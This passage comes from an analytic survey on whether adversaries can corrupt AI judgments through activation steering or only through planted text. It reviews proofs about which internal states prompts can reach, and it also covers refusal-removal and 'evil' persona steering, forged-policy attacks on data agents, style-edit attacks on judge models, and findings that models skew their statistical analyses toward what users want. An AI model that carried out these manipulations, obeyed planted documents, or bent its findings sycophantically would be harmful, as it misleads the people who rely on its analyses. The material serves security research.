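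An internal state is *prompt-reachable* if some text input produces it without any intervention. Mishra and colleagues frame the problem as whether the function from prompts to activations is surjective, meaning that every point in its target space is the output for some input. If it were, each steered activation r + λv would have a prompt that produces it, and an adversary could in principle search for that prompt and plant it in a report. If it isn't, there may be no text that produces the exact activation the adversary wants.

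### Different prompts give different activations

The proof builds on a result about unsteered models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) showed that a standard language model almost never gives two different prompts the same activation at the last token. A function that never gives two inputs the same output is called injective. The result is not obvious, because several of the model's components discard information on their own. Normalisation, for example, rescales every vector to a standard size, which discards its original length.

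Their proof treats the activation as a function of the model's weights. Take two different prompts s and s′, write r(s; θ) for the activation that a model with weights θ computes at the last token of s, and define

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

This is the squared distance between the two activations, so it is zero only for weights that make the prompts collide. The model's components are all real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. If even one choice of weights separates the two prompts, the distance is not zero everywhere.

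Nikolaou and colleagues construct such weights by hand. If the prompts end in different tokens, they switch off everything except the numbers that identify each token and its position. If the prompts differ only before the last token, they set one attention head to copy information from the first point of difference. Training begins from randomly drawn weights, which have zero probability of falling in a set with no volume. They also prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, has zero probability of moving the weights into that set later.

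They also looked for collisions in real models. Among about five billion pairs drawn from 100,000 prompts, no two activations coincided in any model or layer. The closest pair in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every token in the vocabulary to each, one at a time, and found no match among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

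If no two prompts share an activation, the activations identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers a prompt from its activations at one layer. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that activation, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. On GPT-2 Small it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error, taking 28 seconds on average.

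### Why a steered activation matches no prompt

A model has a finite vocabulary and a limited context, so it can receive only finitely many prompts. Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens. But the activations produced by all possible prompts are still separate points in a continuous space, and together they take up no volume. If someone adds a vector drawn at random, the probability of landing exactly on one of those points is zero. Mishra and colleagues cover this case first.

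Researchers who steer for truthfulness or sycophancy don't use random vectors, though. The usual vector v is a difference of mean activations, so it depends on the same weights as the activations that text can produce. Adding v to one of those activations might conceivably give another. For instance, if v happened to equal r(s′) − r(s), adding it to the activation for s would give exactly the activation for s′.

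The second theorem deals with this case by applying the earlier method to a new function:

g(θ) = ‖r(s′; θ) − (r(s; θ) + v(θ))‖²

Here v includes the steering strength. As before, g is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with zero volume, so one choice of weights with g above zero rules out the first case. When s and s′ have different lengths, Mishra and colleagues choose weights that switch off everything except the position information, so each activation depends only on the length of its prompt. The steering vector then closes the gap only if every example with the trait is as long as s′ and every example without it is as long as s. They build other weights for prompts of equal length that differ in the last token or earlier.

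To exclude such coincidences, they assume that the example prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. The second assumption is too strong as worded, since chat software normally opens every prompt with the same markers. The proof seems to need only that the examples don't happen to reproduce the exact difference between s and s′. Under that weaker assumption, the theorem covers the sycophancy vectors that Vennemeyer and colleagues computed by subtracting means. Sparse autoencoder features come from a separately trained network, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them, although the counting argument makes an exact match look just as unlikely.

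The third theorem covers an attacker who picks the target prompt first and builds the vector to force a match. In the two-number example used earlier, let the activation at the last token be (1.0, 0.8) for the honest prompt and (2.5, 1.2) for the target prompt. Adding (1.5, 0.4) to the first gives the second. Suppose both texts continue with one more token, where the unsteered activations are (0.7, 1.1) and (1.9, 1.3). Adding the same vector to the first now gives (2.2, 1.5) instead of (1.9, 1.3). Mishra and colleagues prove that a vector built in this way almost surely fails to produce a match at the next token. Since steering usually adds the same vector at every token the model writes, a match at a single token doesn't make the two computations the same.

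The theorem does not cover a vector that changes from token to token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which treats prompting as a kind of steering and tries to imitate it, suggests that such changes matter. It found that popular steering methods do not reproduce how prompts act inside a model, and that imitation improved when the steering strength varied by token.

An earlier theorem appears to support the opposite conclusion. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output is produced by some input. Each transformer block adds a correction to its input x, giving x + f(LN(x)). LN is a normalisation step that keeps the size of its output within a fixed limit, so the correction f(LN(x)) is limited too. For any target y, the function y − f(LN(x))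 therefore maps a large enough ball of inputs into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, some x in the ball is mapped to itself, so x = y − f(LN(x)), which means x + f(LN(x)) = y. The block can produce any y, and so can a stack of such blocks.

The two results are compatible because they allow different inputs. Jiang and Haghtalab let the attacker freely choose the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent tokens when they enter the network. This let them make GPT-2 produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model's training ended. A person who types a prompt has to use the fixed embeddings of real tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorems do not directly apply to such prompts. The network can reach any activation, but text can't produce all of them because it offers only a finite set of inputs.

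### Tests on three small models

Mishra and colleagues illustrated the theorems on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B, three chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They chose small models because they wanted to try every token in the vocabulary, which takes a lot of compute. They used only two steering vectors, with ten prompts for each. Subtracting a refusal vector made the models answer harmful requests they would otherwise decline, and adding a persona vector for "evil" gave them a malicious character.

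SIPIT first recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and every prompt, because no token in the vocabulary produced an activation close enough to count as a match.

They then made the algorithm choose the nearest token anyway. In most cases this reconstructed the original prompt exactly, and the models responded to the reconstructed prompts as they would without steering. One test question was how to get ahead in a career quickly. Under "evil" steering, the Llama model recommended sabotaging anyone who stood in the way. The nearest prompt to that steered state was the same career question, which the unsteered model answered with advice about goals and skills. Steering had moved the activations away from the original prompt, but increasing its strength didn't bring them closer to a different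 one.

This test considers only prompts of the same length as the original, so a longer prompt could still match the steered activations. To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed between 1 and 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the test request. The Llama model began to comply at 32 to 64 examples. If the examples worked the same way as steering, the model's activations should have moved closer to the steered ones as examples were added. Instead, they were closest with no examples and moved further away as the number grew. The other two models showed a similar but flatter trend.

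The growing distance is weaker evidence than it may seem, because any long passage placed before a request changes the activations somewhat. The more useful finding is that the model's behaviour moved closer to the steered behaviour, while its activations did not move closer to the steered activations. This mismatch was even clearer when the researchers put a steered answer in the prompt and told the Llama model to copy it. The model reproduced the answer word for word, but its activations on those words still differed from the steered ones.

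Mishra and colleagues also tried an automatic prompt optimiser, but it mostly produced requests to repeat the desired answer and didn't reproduce the steered activations. They then trained up to 15 "soft tokens", vectors placed before the prompt that need not correspond to any real token, and these didn't reproduce the steered answers either. The theorems don't cover soft tokens, and Jiang and Haghtalab's result suggests that free vectors should be able to do much more than text, although here they made up only a short prefix. The soft tokens may therefore have failed because the search was difficult, and the same may be true of the other prompt searches. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't rule out a matching prompt, so the claim that none exists depends on the proof.

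### One weakness without the other

If steering and prompting exploit different weaknesses, a defence might remove one and leave the other. Mishra and colleagues tested this by comparing steering with a simple text attack on refusal, using seven models and 572 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases, so the figures measure whether a model refused, not how harmful its answer was.

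On six ordinary chat models, the text attack succeeded between 77% and almost 100% of the time, and steering succeeded between 98% and 100% of the time. The seventh model was a version of Llama-3-8B that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. The text attack never succeeded against this model, but steering broke its refusals 91% of the time. On the ordinary version of Llama-3-8B, the text attack succeeded 93% of the time and steering 99%.

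Predicting from the steering results that text would also work would have been right for six of the seven models. But steering succeeded so often on all seven that its scores barely indicated which model the text attack would fail on. The two versions of Llama-3-8B differed by 8 points under steering and by 93 under the text attack. One failed text attack doesn't show that a model is safe from text, since a determined attacker would try others.

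Mishra and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report a model's vulnerability to prompts separately from its control through activations. They accept that steering is a real risk when an adversary can change activations directly, as Wang and Shu's attacker could. When an adversary can only plant a report, evaluators also need evidence that text can cause the internal changes, because a successful steering experiment shows only that the model is sensitive to them.

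*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) steered models along directions for attributes such as gender while they judged creditworthiness and legal cases. Steering indicated substantial bias in most of the models, while standard tests that only change the wording of the input often found little. On its own, this result is open to the objection that no real loan application puts a model in those states. But the researchers also ran a different text test, which added information about gender through masculine or feminine names, and it exposed risks that the standard text test had missed. This second test provided evidence about what text can do, in an area that the steering result had suggested checking.

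### Exact matches and near misses

The theorems exclude only exact matches. If the steered activation is (2.5, 1.2) and some prompt produces (2.499, 1.201), the steered state still counts as unreachable, although the later layers would probably process the two almost identically. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close a prompt can get. Attackers have searched for inputs that approximate internal targets, and a later section covers their results.

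Requiring an exact match is a strict standard even for comparing two ordinary texts. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the injectivity proof from activations to the probabilities a model assigns to its next token. By that reasoning, two paraphrases of a report on the factory almost never give exactly the same probabilities, even if both lead the model to write "60%". An adversary would be satisfied with either paraphrase. A later section discusses whether producing the same effect is enough.

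The proofs also assume that weights and activations are real numbers with unlimited precision. Computers store them with a fixed number of bits, which reverses the counting argument for long inputs. An activation in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 entries, so at 16 bits each it can take 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. There are more possible prompts of about 2,000 tokens than that, so some must share an activation. For an input as long as forty reports, counting alone therefore can't rule out a prompt that matches a particular steered state, though it doesn't show that one exists. Mishra and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They repeated their experiments on a 4-bit version of the Llama model and found the same pattern.

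Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how far steering departs from a model's normal operation. They gave models prompts that demonstrated a task with shuffled, and therefore wrong, answers, then steered the models towards doing the task correctly. For comparison, they measured how much the activation changed when the prompt contained the correct answers instead. The vectors that worked were 77 times as large as this natural change typically was for Qwen, which was putting verbs into the past tense, and 26 times as large for Llama, which was translating into Spanish. Vectors of natural size had little effect. Copying in the activation from the correct prompt at the steered layer alone also had less than 2% of the effect of copying it in at every remaining layer.

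In these two cases, then, steering made a much larger change than a slightly different prompt might make. Shih and colleagues had selected the settings because steering worked well in them, so the results don't show how common such large changes are. In the same paper, another internal edit did behave like a real change of state. The researchers trained models to track the state of a simple puzzle, then altered the internal record of the current state while leaving the written one unchanged. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of test items. Changing an activation can therefore alter something the model goes on to use, but showing this requires testing the later computation.

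Steering can also stay closer to natural activations if researchers design it to. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared two ways of steering models on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Adding a vector moved activations in a straight line, far from the region that natural activations occupy. Following a curved path fitted to that region gave outputs more like those of an unsteered model. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) proved that under certain conditions, changing one token's activation can exactly reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on a single attention head. They don't claim this for a whole model, and the adversary would have to find a prompt that imitates a given edit, which is the reverse of what their proof does.

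Mishra and colleagues did not test truthfulness or sycophancy, and their results for refusal may be a poor guide to either. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so an attacker has to overcome that training, whereas a user can often trigger sycophancy just by stating an opinion. Mishra and colleagues also acknowledge that a text attack may work as well as steering while producing quite different activations. An adversary with such a text would not need a steering vector, and might not need access to the model's weights.

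## The view that ordinary text is enough

On a third view, an adversary can easily corrupt a model's judgments with ordinary text, without knowing which activations the text produces. A forged memo, a leading request or a change of style can alter a model's conclusions, the scores it gives to work and its stated confidence, and none of these requires technical skill. Stealing weights and searching them for truth directions would therefore be wasted effort.

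The most useful evidence comes from experiments where the correct answer is known and stays the same when the text changes. Otherwise, a model that changes its estimate might be responding reasonably to new evidence, as with the forged invoice for missile casings.

### Conclusions drawn from data

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a user's wishes alter a statistical analysis. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. The mergers gradually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in three other departments. By the end of the period, the average effect across all six departments was 4.17%. Standard methods that average over all the months after the merger, including those when the effect was still growing, give about 2%. A competent analyst could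 defend either estimate, but could not defend an estimate of zero.

Allen and Peterson gave fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI the same data file, and the models could write and run code to analyze it. In the neutral version of the request, the user wanted to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. In one of the other two versions, the user wanted to show that they do, and in the other, that they don't. Allen and Peterson ran each request 15 or 30 times per model, then did the same with a copy of the data in which the hospitals were relabelled as shops, for a total of 2,160 analyses. GPT-5.2 extracted the conclusions without being told which model or request had produced them. A research assistant independently coded 46 of the responses and mostly agreed with GPT-5.2.

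The models that did best on the neutral request generally reported a larger effect when the user wanted one and a smaller effect when the user wanted none. The drop was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. The user had only stated a goal, without offering new data or claiming to believe anything. This is sycophancy in the analysis itself, which tests of whether a model agrees with a stated belief could miss. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* found a low rate of sycophancy with neutral prompts, but this is only limited reassurance, because Allen and Peterson's requests were also plain instructions for a piece of work.

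The choice of method accounted for some of the change. Allowing for the gradual build-up of the effect is good practice and can make the estimate larger. Few analyses did this, and those that did came disproportionately from the leading models when the user wanted to show a price rise. A reviewer who read one of these analyses would find a sensible method correctly applied, and could see the fault only by comparing it with the analysis that the same model produces for a user who wants the opposite result.

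A request to "show" an effect could be a request for advocacy, as when a lawyer asks a colleague for the best case. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model could present its findings charitably, or add caveats, without changing the estimate. That seems right if the user will treat the estimate as a finding, but it is less clear if the user knows they have asked for one side of an argument.

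Allen and Peterson also conclude that accuracy and stability trade off, so that choosing the most capable model may mean choosing one that bends more easily. They measure how far a model bends as

(neutral estimate − estimate when the user wants no effect) / neutral estimate

and average this over the six departments. A model that ignores the user's wish scores 0, and one whose estimate falls to nothing scores 1. Because the measure is a proportion, it is hard on accurate models. Suppose one model wrongly finds a 10% rise and moves to 8% under pressure, while another correctly finds 2% and moves to zero. Both have moved by two points, but the first scores 0.2 and the second scores 1. The leading models also lost the most on a separate nine-point mark for method and accuracy, though they had further to fall. The evidence that these models bent to the user's wish is therefore stronger than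 the evidence that their ability made them do so. All fourteen date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

The experiment did not include an attacker. An outsider who can only plant a report doesn't write the analyst's request, and so gains from this tendency only if the analyst already wants the same conclusion as the adversary. That may happen fairly often. If an agency's leaders are known to suspect the factory, someone will eventually ask the model to show that the factory makes missile parts. The adversary could also try to create the expectation with planted text. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, some models nearly always followed a fictitious expert's wrong answers, which suggests that this could work, but those models were answering exam questions rather than analysing data.

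Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, studied planted content directly. Data agents are systems in which a language model queries an organisation's databases, runs calculations and writes up the results. The attackers could supply data or type requests, but could not touch the model or the software around it. The researchers tested four open-source agents and, in May 2026, two commercial services, Databricks Genie Code and Google's BigQuery agent. Four of their fourteen techniques aimed to make the agent report a wrong figure. The researchers tried each technique 25 times per system, using five versions of the attack on each of five databases, and counted a success when the agent's figure came within 10% of the one the attacker wanted.

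| What the attacker planted | Databricks | BigQuery | Four open-source agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| False facts or rules in database fields | 24% | 8% | 0–40% |
| Misleading content in a file that the agent converts into data | 44% | Not tested | 8–76% |
| A false rule in a document that conflicts with the database | 80% | 84% | 0–100% |
| A forged policy that looks newer or more complete than the real one | 80% | 88% | 8–68% |

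False facts in database fields often failed because the agents never retrieved them. Planting them in documents worked much better on the commercial services. When two sources conflicted, the agents had no rule for deciding between them and tended to follow whichever looked more authoritative. The BigQuery figures apply only to cases where the planted text has reached the agent, because the researchers supplied it as plain text to isolate the decision about what to trust. The lowest open-source figures come mostly from an agent that often failed to connect to the database, so they don't indicate good defences.

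Five of the six techniques for hijacking the Databricks agent to make it break a rule never succeeded, and the sixth succeeded 4% of the time. In many of the failed attempts, the agent cited the policy it had to follow. But it reported the attacker's revenue figure in 80% of attempts that used a conflicting document or a forged policy. A wrong revenue figure, like the factory estimate, breaks no policy that the agent could cite.

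Most of the open-source results come from agents running DeepSeek-V3.2, so Wang and colleagues also ran one agent, DB-GPT, with three other models. The conflicting document worked in 52% of attempts with DeepSeek-V3.2, but in only 12% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2 and 8% with Gemini 3 Flash. The forged policy's success rate varied less between models, from 28% with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash to 36% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 44% with Sonnet 4.6. A few attacks worked on all four models, including some that presented cutting off high values as a legitimate statistical choice.

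These attacks are more like the forged invoice than a hidden trigger. A new employee who found two conflicting policies might also follow the one that looked more recent, though a careful employee would ask which was in force. Knowing a model's activations would probably add little to such a forgery, because the document works by looking official and the adversary already knows what official documents look like.

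### Assessments of code

Running a program shows what it does, which makes code a good test of whether a model has been misled. Bernstein, Beste and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know This Function*, exploited models' tendency to assume that a familiar routine does what it usually does. They made small changes to well-known routines, such as one for finding prime numbers, so that they gave a different result. They then inserted the altered routine into a larger program in which one branch depended on its output. A model that assumed the usual result would follow the wrong branch. The insertion left the larger program's output unchanged, so it affected only how the model read the code.

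The experiment inserted ten altered routines into 50 short Python programs whose output the models could normally predict. As a control, it inserted the unaltered routines into the same programs, in case the models were struggling only because the code was longer. The table gives the share of outputs that each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Original program | Harmless routine added | Altered routine added | Altered routine, with warning |
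|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 93.5% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 77.2% | 17.1% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.2% | 88.2% | 24.1% | 27.0% |

For GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 93.5% with the harmless routine to 8.9% with the altered one, so the small change caused the failure, not the extra code. Warning the model made almost no difference, even though the warning explained the attack, gave an example and included an instruction to check the logic instead of relying on familiarity. The attack also still worked when the code was translated into three other programming languages, and replacing every name in the routine with random letters weakened it only slightly. This suggests that the models were responding to the structure of the code rather than to a label such as "sort".

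Bernstein and colleagues did all this without weights or gradients. They had GPT-4o write familiar routines and alter them, then kept the alterations that misled it. A thousand attempts yielded 80 to 90 working examples in each of two trials, one using textbook routines and the other using code like that found in real projects. They estimated that each working example cost a few cents. The same routines misled Claude and Gemini, though less often. An attacker would therefore gain something by practising on the target model, but could do so through an ordinary paid account.

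These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers chose fast models over ones that reason at length before answering. In exploratory tests on three reasoning models from 2025 (o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), most of the altered routines failed, but one that still worked cut the models' success from 100% to 13% on average. The 8.9% figure therefore applies to an older kind of model. Reasoning appears to remove most of the weakness, and a reviewer that ran the program would not depend on the model's reading of it.

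### Scores from judge models

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies of judge models and security, several of which report attacks that use only text. Raina and colleagues used a small open model to find short phrases that raised the score of almost any text they were added to, and the phrases also worked on GPT-3.5. Judges were more vulnerable when they gave absolute scores than when they compared two texts. Zhao and colleagues showed that judges meant to check answers against a known solution accepted stock openings with no content as correct up to 80% of the time. Maloyan and Namiot's attacks succeeded in 50–68% of attempts on open models, on average, and in 27–44% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

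Many of these attacks add material that a human reader would find odd. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, tried to raise scores by changing only an answer's style. Their method chooses among eight kinds of edit, such as adding length or changing the tone, drawn from earlier research on what raises judges' scores. A second model makes the edit, the judge scores the result, and the method uses that score to choose the next edit. It keeps a pool of the best versions and runs for 25 rounds, without access to the judge's weights.

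The tests covered five judges, all from 2024 or 2025: o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. On questions used to rank chatbots, with single answers scored from 1 to 9, the average gain ranged from 1.35 points for Llama to 2.01 for Qwen. Scores rose for more than 65% of attacked answers. The method beat every prompt-injection and jailbreak technique tested, though it had 25 attempts and each injection had only one. Most edited answers kept over 90% of their meaning, according to a model that compared them with the originals. Changes in style also raised scores on questions with objective answers, where style should have mattered least.

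Part of such a gain can come from luck. A judge's scores vary from run to run, so the best of 25 scores will tend to exceed the first even if the edits do nothing. Yang and colleagues also tested edits chosen at random over the same number of rounds, which gives a better comparison. In a test on reviews of research papers, DeepSeek-R1's average score rose from 5.67 to 7.31 with random edits and to 7.63 with learned ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 5.28 to 7.18 and 7.44, respectively. For the other three judges, learned edits raised the score by less than half a point in total. Most of the benefit therefore came from trying many stylistic edits, and learning which ones a judge preferred added a little more.

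The learning mattered because the judges had different preferences. All five tended to give higher scores to longer text and italics, but special characters raised scores from Gemini and Qwen and lowered them from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. An attacker would need feedback from the target judge, or from a close copy, to discover such preferences. Edits tuned to one judge often failed on another.

### Stated confidence

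The 30% in the factory example is a statement of how sure the model is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small changes to a question can alter the confidence a model reports in its answer. They used general, medical and common-misconception questions, and asked for confidence in four ways, from a bare percentage to a separate figure for each step of the reasoning. Their attacks replaced words with synonyms, added typing errors, or swapped and removed words, and used only the model's replies to find and keep the changes that lowered its stated confidence.

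The models in the main tests, Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, are old and weak by current standards. On average, replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence on 29% of questions, and the mixture of substitutions, swaps and removals lowered it on 43%. Where an attack worked, confidence fell by about 18 points. Averaged over all questions, the falls were 5.8 and 7.6 points. The largest fall was roughly 30%.

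The attacks often changed the answers too, although Obadinma and Zhu did not search for wrong answers. The synonym attack changed 22% of the answers that had been right, and the mixed attack changed 42%. Some of this may be reasonable, since a careful reader might also be less sure about a question with a word missing, or read it differently.

The attack's effect depended heavily on how the model was asked to report its confidence. When GPT-3.5 gave only an answer and a percentage on TruthfulQA, the mixed attack lowered its average confidence from 94.1% to 93.4%. When it also gave a percentage for each step, the average fell from 68.8% to 58.7%. An agency that asks its model for detailed uncertainty might therefore give an attacker more opportunity to distort the model's confidence, at least if the model is similar to GPT-3.5.

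All the attacks aimed to lower confidence. That would suit an adversary who runs the factory and wants the analysts to dismiss a correct warning, but the results don't show that similar edits could raise an estimate from 30% to 60%. The models also reported confidence in their answers to short questions, not the probability of an event that many documents bear on. These results are the hardest in this section to extend to a current model used for analysis.

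### Summaries and rewrites

A summary can misrepresent its source even when the source contains nothing false. Bernstein and colleagues tested this by giving models the source code of a web page and asking for a summary of the text a visitor would see. Using the same kind of altered routine as before, they added irrelevant text that a browser would never display but that a model would expect to appear if it misread the code. They counted a summary as correct if it described the visible page and left out the hidden text.

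With a harmless routine in the code, the three models summarised 65.5% of pages correctly on average. With the altered routine, the average fell to 12.0%, and GPT-4o's score fell from 70.8% to 5.6%. The models were already unreliable at summarising from source code, failing on about a third of the pages in the control condition. Still, the drop is large, and anyone can attempt the attack by publishing a web page and waiting for a system to retrieve it. A person who opened the page to check the summary would see the discrepancy at once, but someone relying on the summary to avoid opening the page would not.

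Bernstein and colleagues also asked the models to rewrite programs in a different style while preserving what they did. The rewrites worked correctly 84.3% of the time when the program contained a harmless routine and 49.7% of the time when it contained an altered one. GPT-4o's success rate fell much less here than in predicting output, from 86.1% to 71.9%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. A model can copy a routine faithfully without working out what it returns, which may explain some of GPT-4o's advantage. A model's failure on one analytic task is therefore a poor guide to how the same text would affect its performance on another.

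### What internal knowledge might still add

These studies show that text can corrupt each of these kinds of judgment. But none of the five experiments compared attackers who knew a model's internals with attackers who didn't, so they can't establish the stronger claim that such knowledge would add nothing. Allen and Peterson's experiment had no attacker. Wang and colleagues, Bernstein and colleagues, and Obadinma and Zhu tested only attackers without access to internals. Yang and colleagues compared their method only with other black-box attacks.

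The survey by Al Masoud and colleagues covers both gradient-based and text-only attacks. Shi and colleagues' JudgeDeceiver, which uses gradients to find text that makes a judge choose the attacker's answer, succeeded in 89% to 99% of attempts. The best of Maloyan and Namiot's text-only attacks had a success rate of 73.8%. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions of success, so the gap may not be due to the gradients. Even if JudgeDeceiver did better in a fair comparison, that would show only that having the weights helps. The attacker doesn't need to understand what the model represents, or find a direction for truth or sycophancy, because the search works directly on the judge's choice.

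An adversary can also rehearse on a stolen copy without looking inside it. The copy could supply the scores that Yang and colleagues' method needs after every edit, but if the deployed model is a commercial product, the adversary might get those scores by paying for access. The copy would be more useful if the model were private or specially trained.

The more often ordinary text succeeds, the less knowledge of a model's internals can improve on it. Against BigQuery's agent, a forged policy succeeded in 88% of attempts, leaving at most 12 percentage points to gain. Against DB-GPT running Gemini 3 Flash, a conflicting document succeeded in 8% of attempts, leaving up to 92 points. If newer models resist crude text better, other methods could become more valuable, provided they still work on those models.

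The same success rate can also be enough for one adversary and too low for another. Someone who submits hundreds of papers to an automated reviewer can tolerate many failures, but someone with a single chance to place a report would value anything that made it more likely to work. The uneven effects of steering suggest that knowledge of a model's internals wouldn't guarantee success, though those results come from adding vectors, not from choosing texts with the help of the model's activations.

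Internal knowledge might also make an attack more selective, as Vennemeyer and colleagues' separate directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement suggest. However, the survey also describes a similarly selective attack that used only text. Ding and colleagues edited the written criteria that a judge model follows, using a search that needed no access to its weights. The judge still did well on the benchmark used to validate it, but its accuracy fell by up to 9.5% on judgments of helpfulness in the target area and 27.9% on judgments of harmlessness. Independent evaluators rated the corrupted criteria as better written than the originals. The attacker would have to supply the judge's instructions, which an outsider with one report cannot do, but the result shows that an attack can be selective and inconspicuous without interpretability.

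A direct test would give two attackers the same model, task, number of attempts and limits on how strange their text may look. One would see only the model's answers, and the other could also use its activations. Any difference in their success, their precision or how ordinary their text looked would measure how much access to the internals helps. Researchers have run searches that use activations, including an attack on an essay grader, and a later section examines how far those results supply the missing comparison.

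## Does text have to reproduce an internal state, or only its effect?

Under the non-surjectivity theorems, almost certainly no prompt produces exactly the activations that steering produces. But an adversary who wants to raise the factory estimate from 30% to 60% only needs a text that gets the model to write 60%, even if the activations differ from those under steering.

Text that reproduces only the effect can therefore do the damage, but this doesn't show that knowledge of a model's internals helps an attacker. If a steering vector and a planted report both raise the estimate to 60% through unrelated changes inside the model, the attacker learned nothing from finding the vector about how to write the report. A steering experiment is informative about text only if the two internal changes have something in common, even if they don't match exactly.

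### A common scale for steering and context

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that activation steering and context both change a model's degree of belief in some *concept*, such as a character it might be playing, and that the model's answer depends on this belief. They infer the belief from the probabilities the model gives to its possible answers.

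The account starts from Bayes' rule, under which the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. For a concept c and its opposite, Bigelow and colleagues arrive at

log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The term b is the log-odds before any steering or examples. The steering strength, written λ earlier, is m, and a converts it into log-odds. N is the number of examples in the context that fit the concept, γ sets how much they count, and α makes each further example count less than the one before.

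If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Earlier research found diminishing returns in long prompts, so the formula multiplies N by a discount of N^(−α). If α is one half, for instance, the evidence grows as the square root of N, and doubling it takes four times as many examples.

Steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds under the assumption that models store concepts as directions. If the model's belief depends on how far the activation lies along a concept's direction, then adding m times that direction changes the log-odds by the same amount for every input. A prior also adds a fixed amount, since it is in place before the evidence arrives, whereas the contribution of context depends on what the examples show.

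### How well the equation fits

The main test used five characters that chat models seldom adopt: psychopathic, Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilist, and convinced that life has no meaning. For each character, the model answered 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether it would say a particular statement. Bigelow and colleagues placed up to 128 earlier questions in the context, with the answers the character would give, and also steered the model with a difference-of-means vector. They combined 25 context lengths with 29 steering strengths and averaged over 100 random contexts for each combination. They then fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and α to the resulting 725 averages for each character and model.

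As the number of examples grew, the probability of an in-character answer rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as the equation implies. With steering towards the character, the steep rise came after fewer examples, and with steering away, it came after more. The fit was tested by repeatedly leaving out the results for two or three neighbouring steering strengths and predicting them from the rest. The predictions correlated with actual behaviour at 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and at 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was also 0.98 for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to take on a character. It was 0.96 on a task without characters, where models learned swapped labels for sentences of financial news.

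These correlations somewhat overstate how well the equation predicts the model's behavior. In much of each grid, the model almost always answers in character, so a formula that puts the steep part of the curve in roughly the right place will correlate well with the data. The number of examples at which in-character answers become more likely than not is harder to predict, but the correlations were still good, at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The held-out cases also used the same characters and context lengths as the fitted ones, so the test mostly shows that the equation can interpolate.

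A good fit doesn't establish that the model reasons with priors and evidence, either. Any process that adds two influences and then converts the total into a probability would produce similar curves. But an adversary benefits from the addition whether or not the Bayesian interpretation is right.

The conditions of the test matter more, because they differ from those an adversary would face. Every example in a context supported the same character, whereas forty reports on a factory would contradict one another. The examples were also earlier turns of a chat in which the model seemed to have already answered in character, and someone who plants a report doesn't write the model's replies. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits that models readily show, such as an interest in science. The equation failed under very strong steering, when the answers drifted towards chance. One small model, phi-4-mini,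 showed no clear response to steering. Bigelow and colleagues add that the equation describes average behaviour better than individual responses, which is a drawback for an adversary who can plant only one report.

### The factory estimate in log-odds

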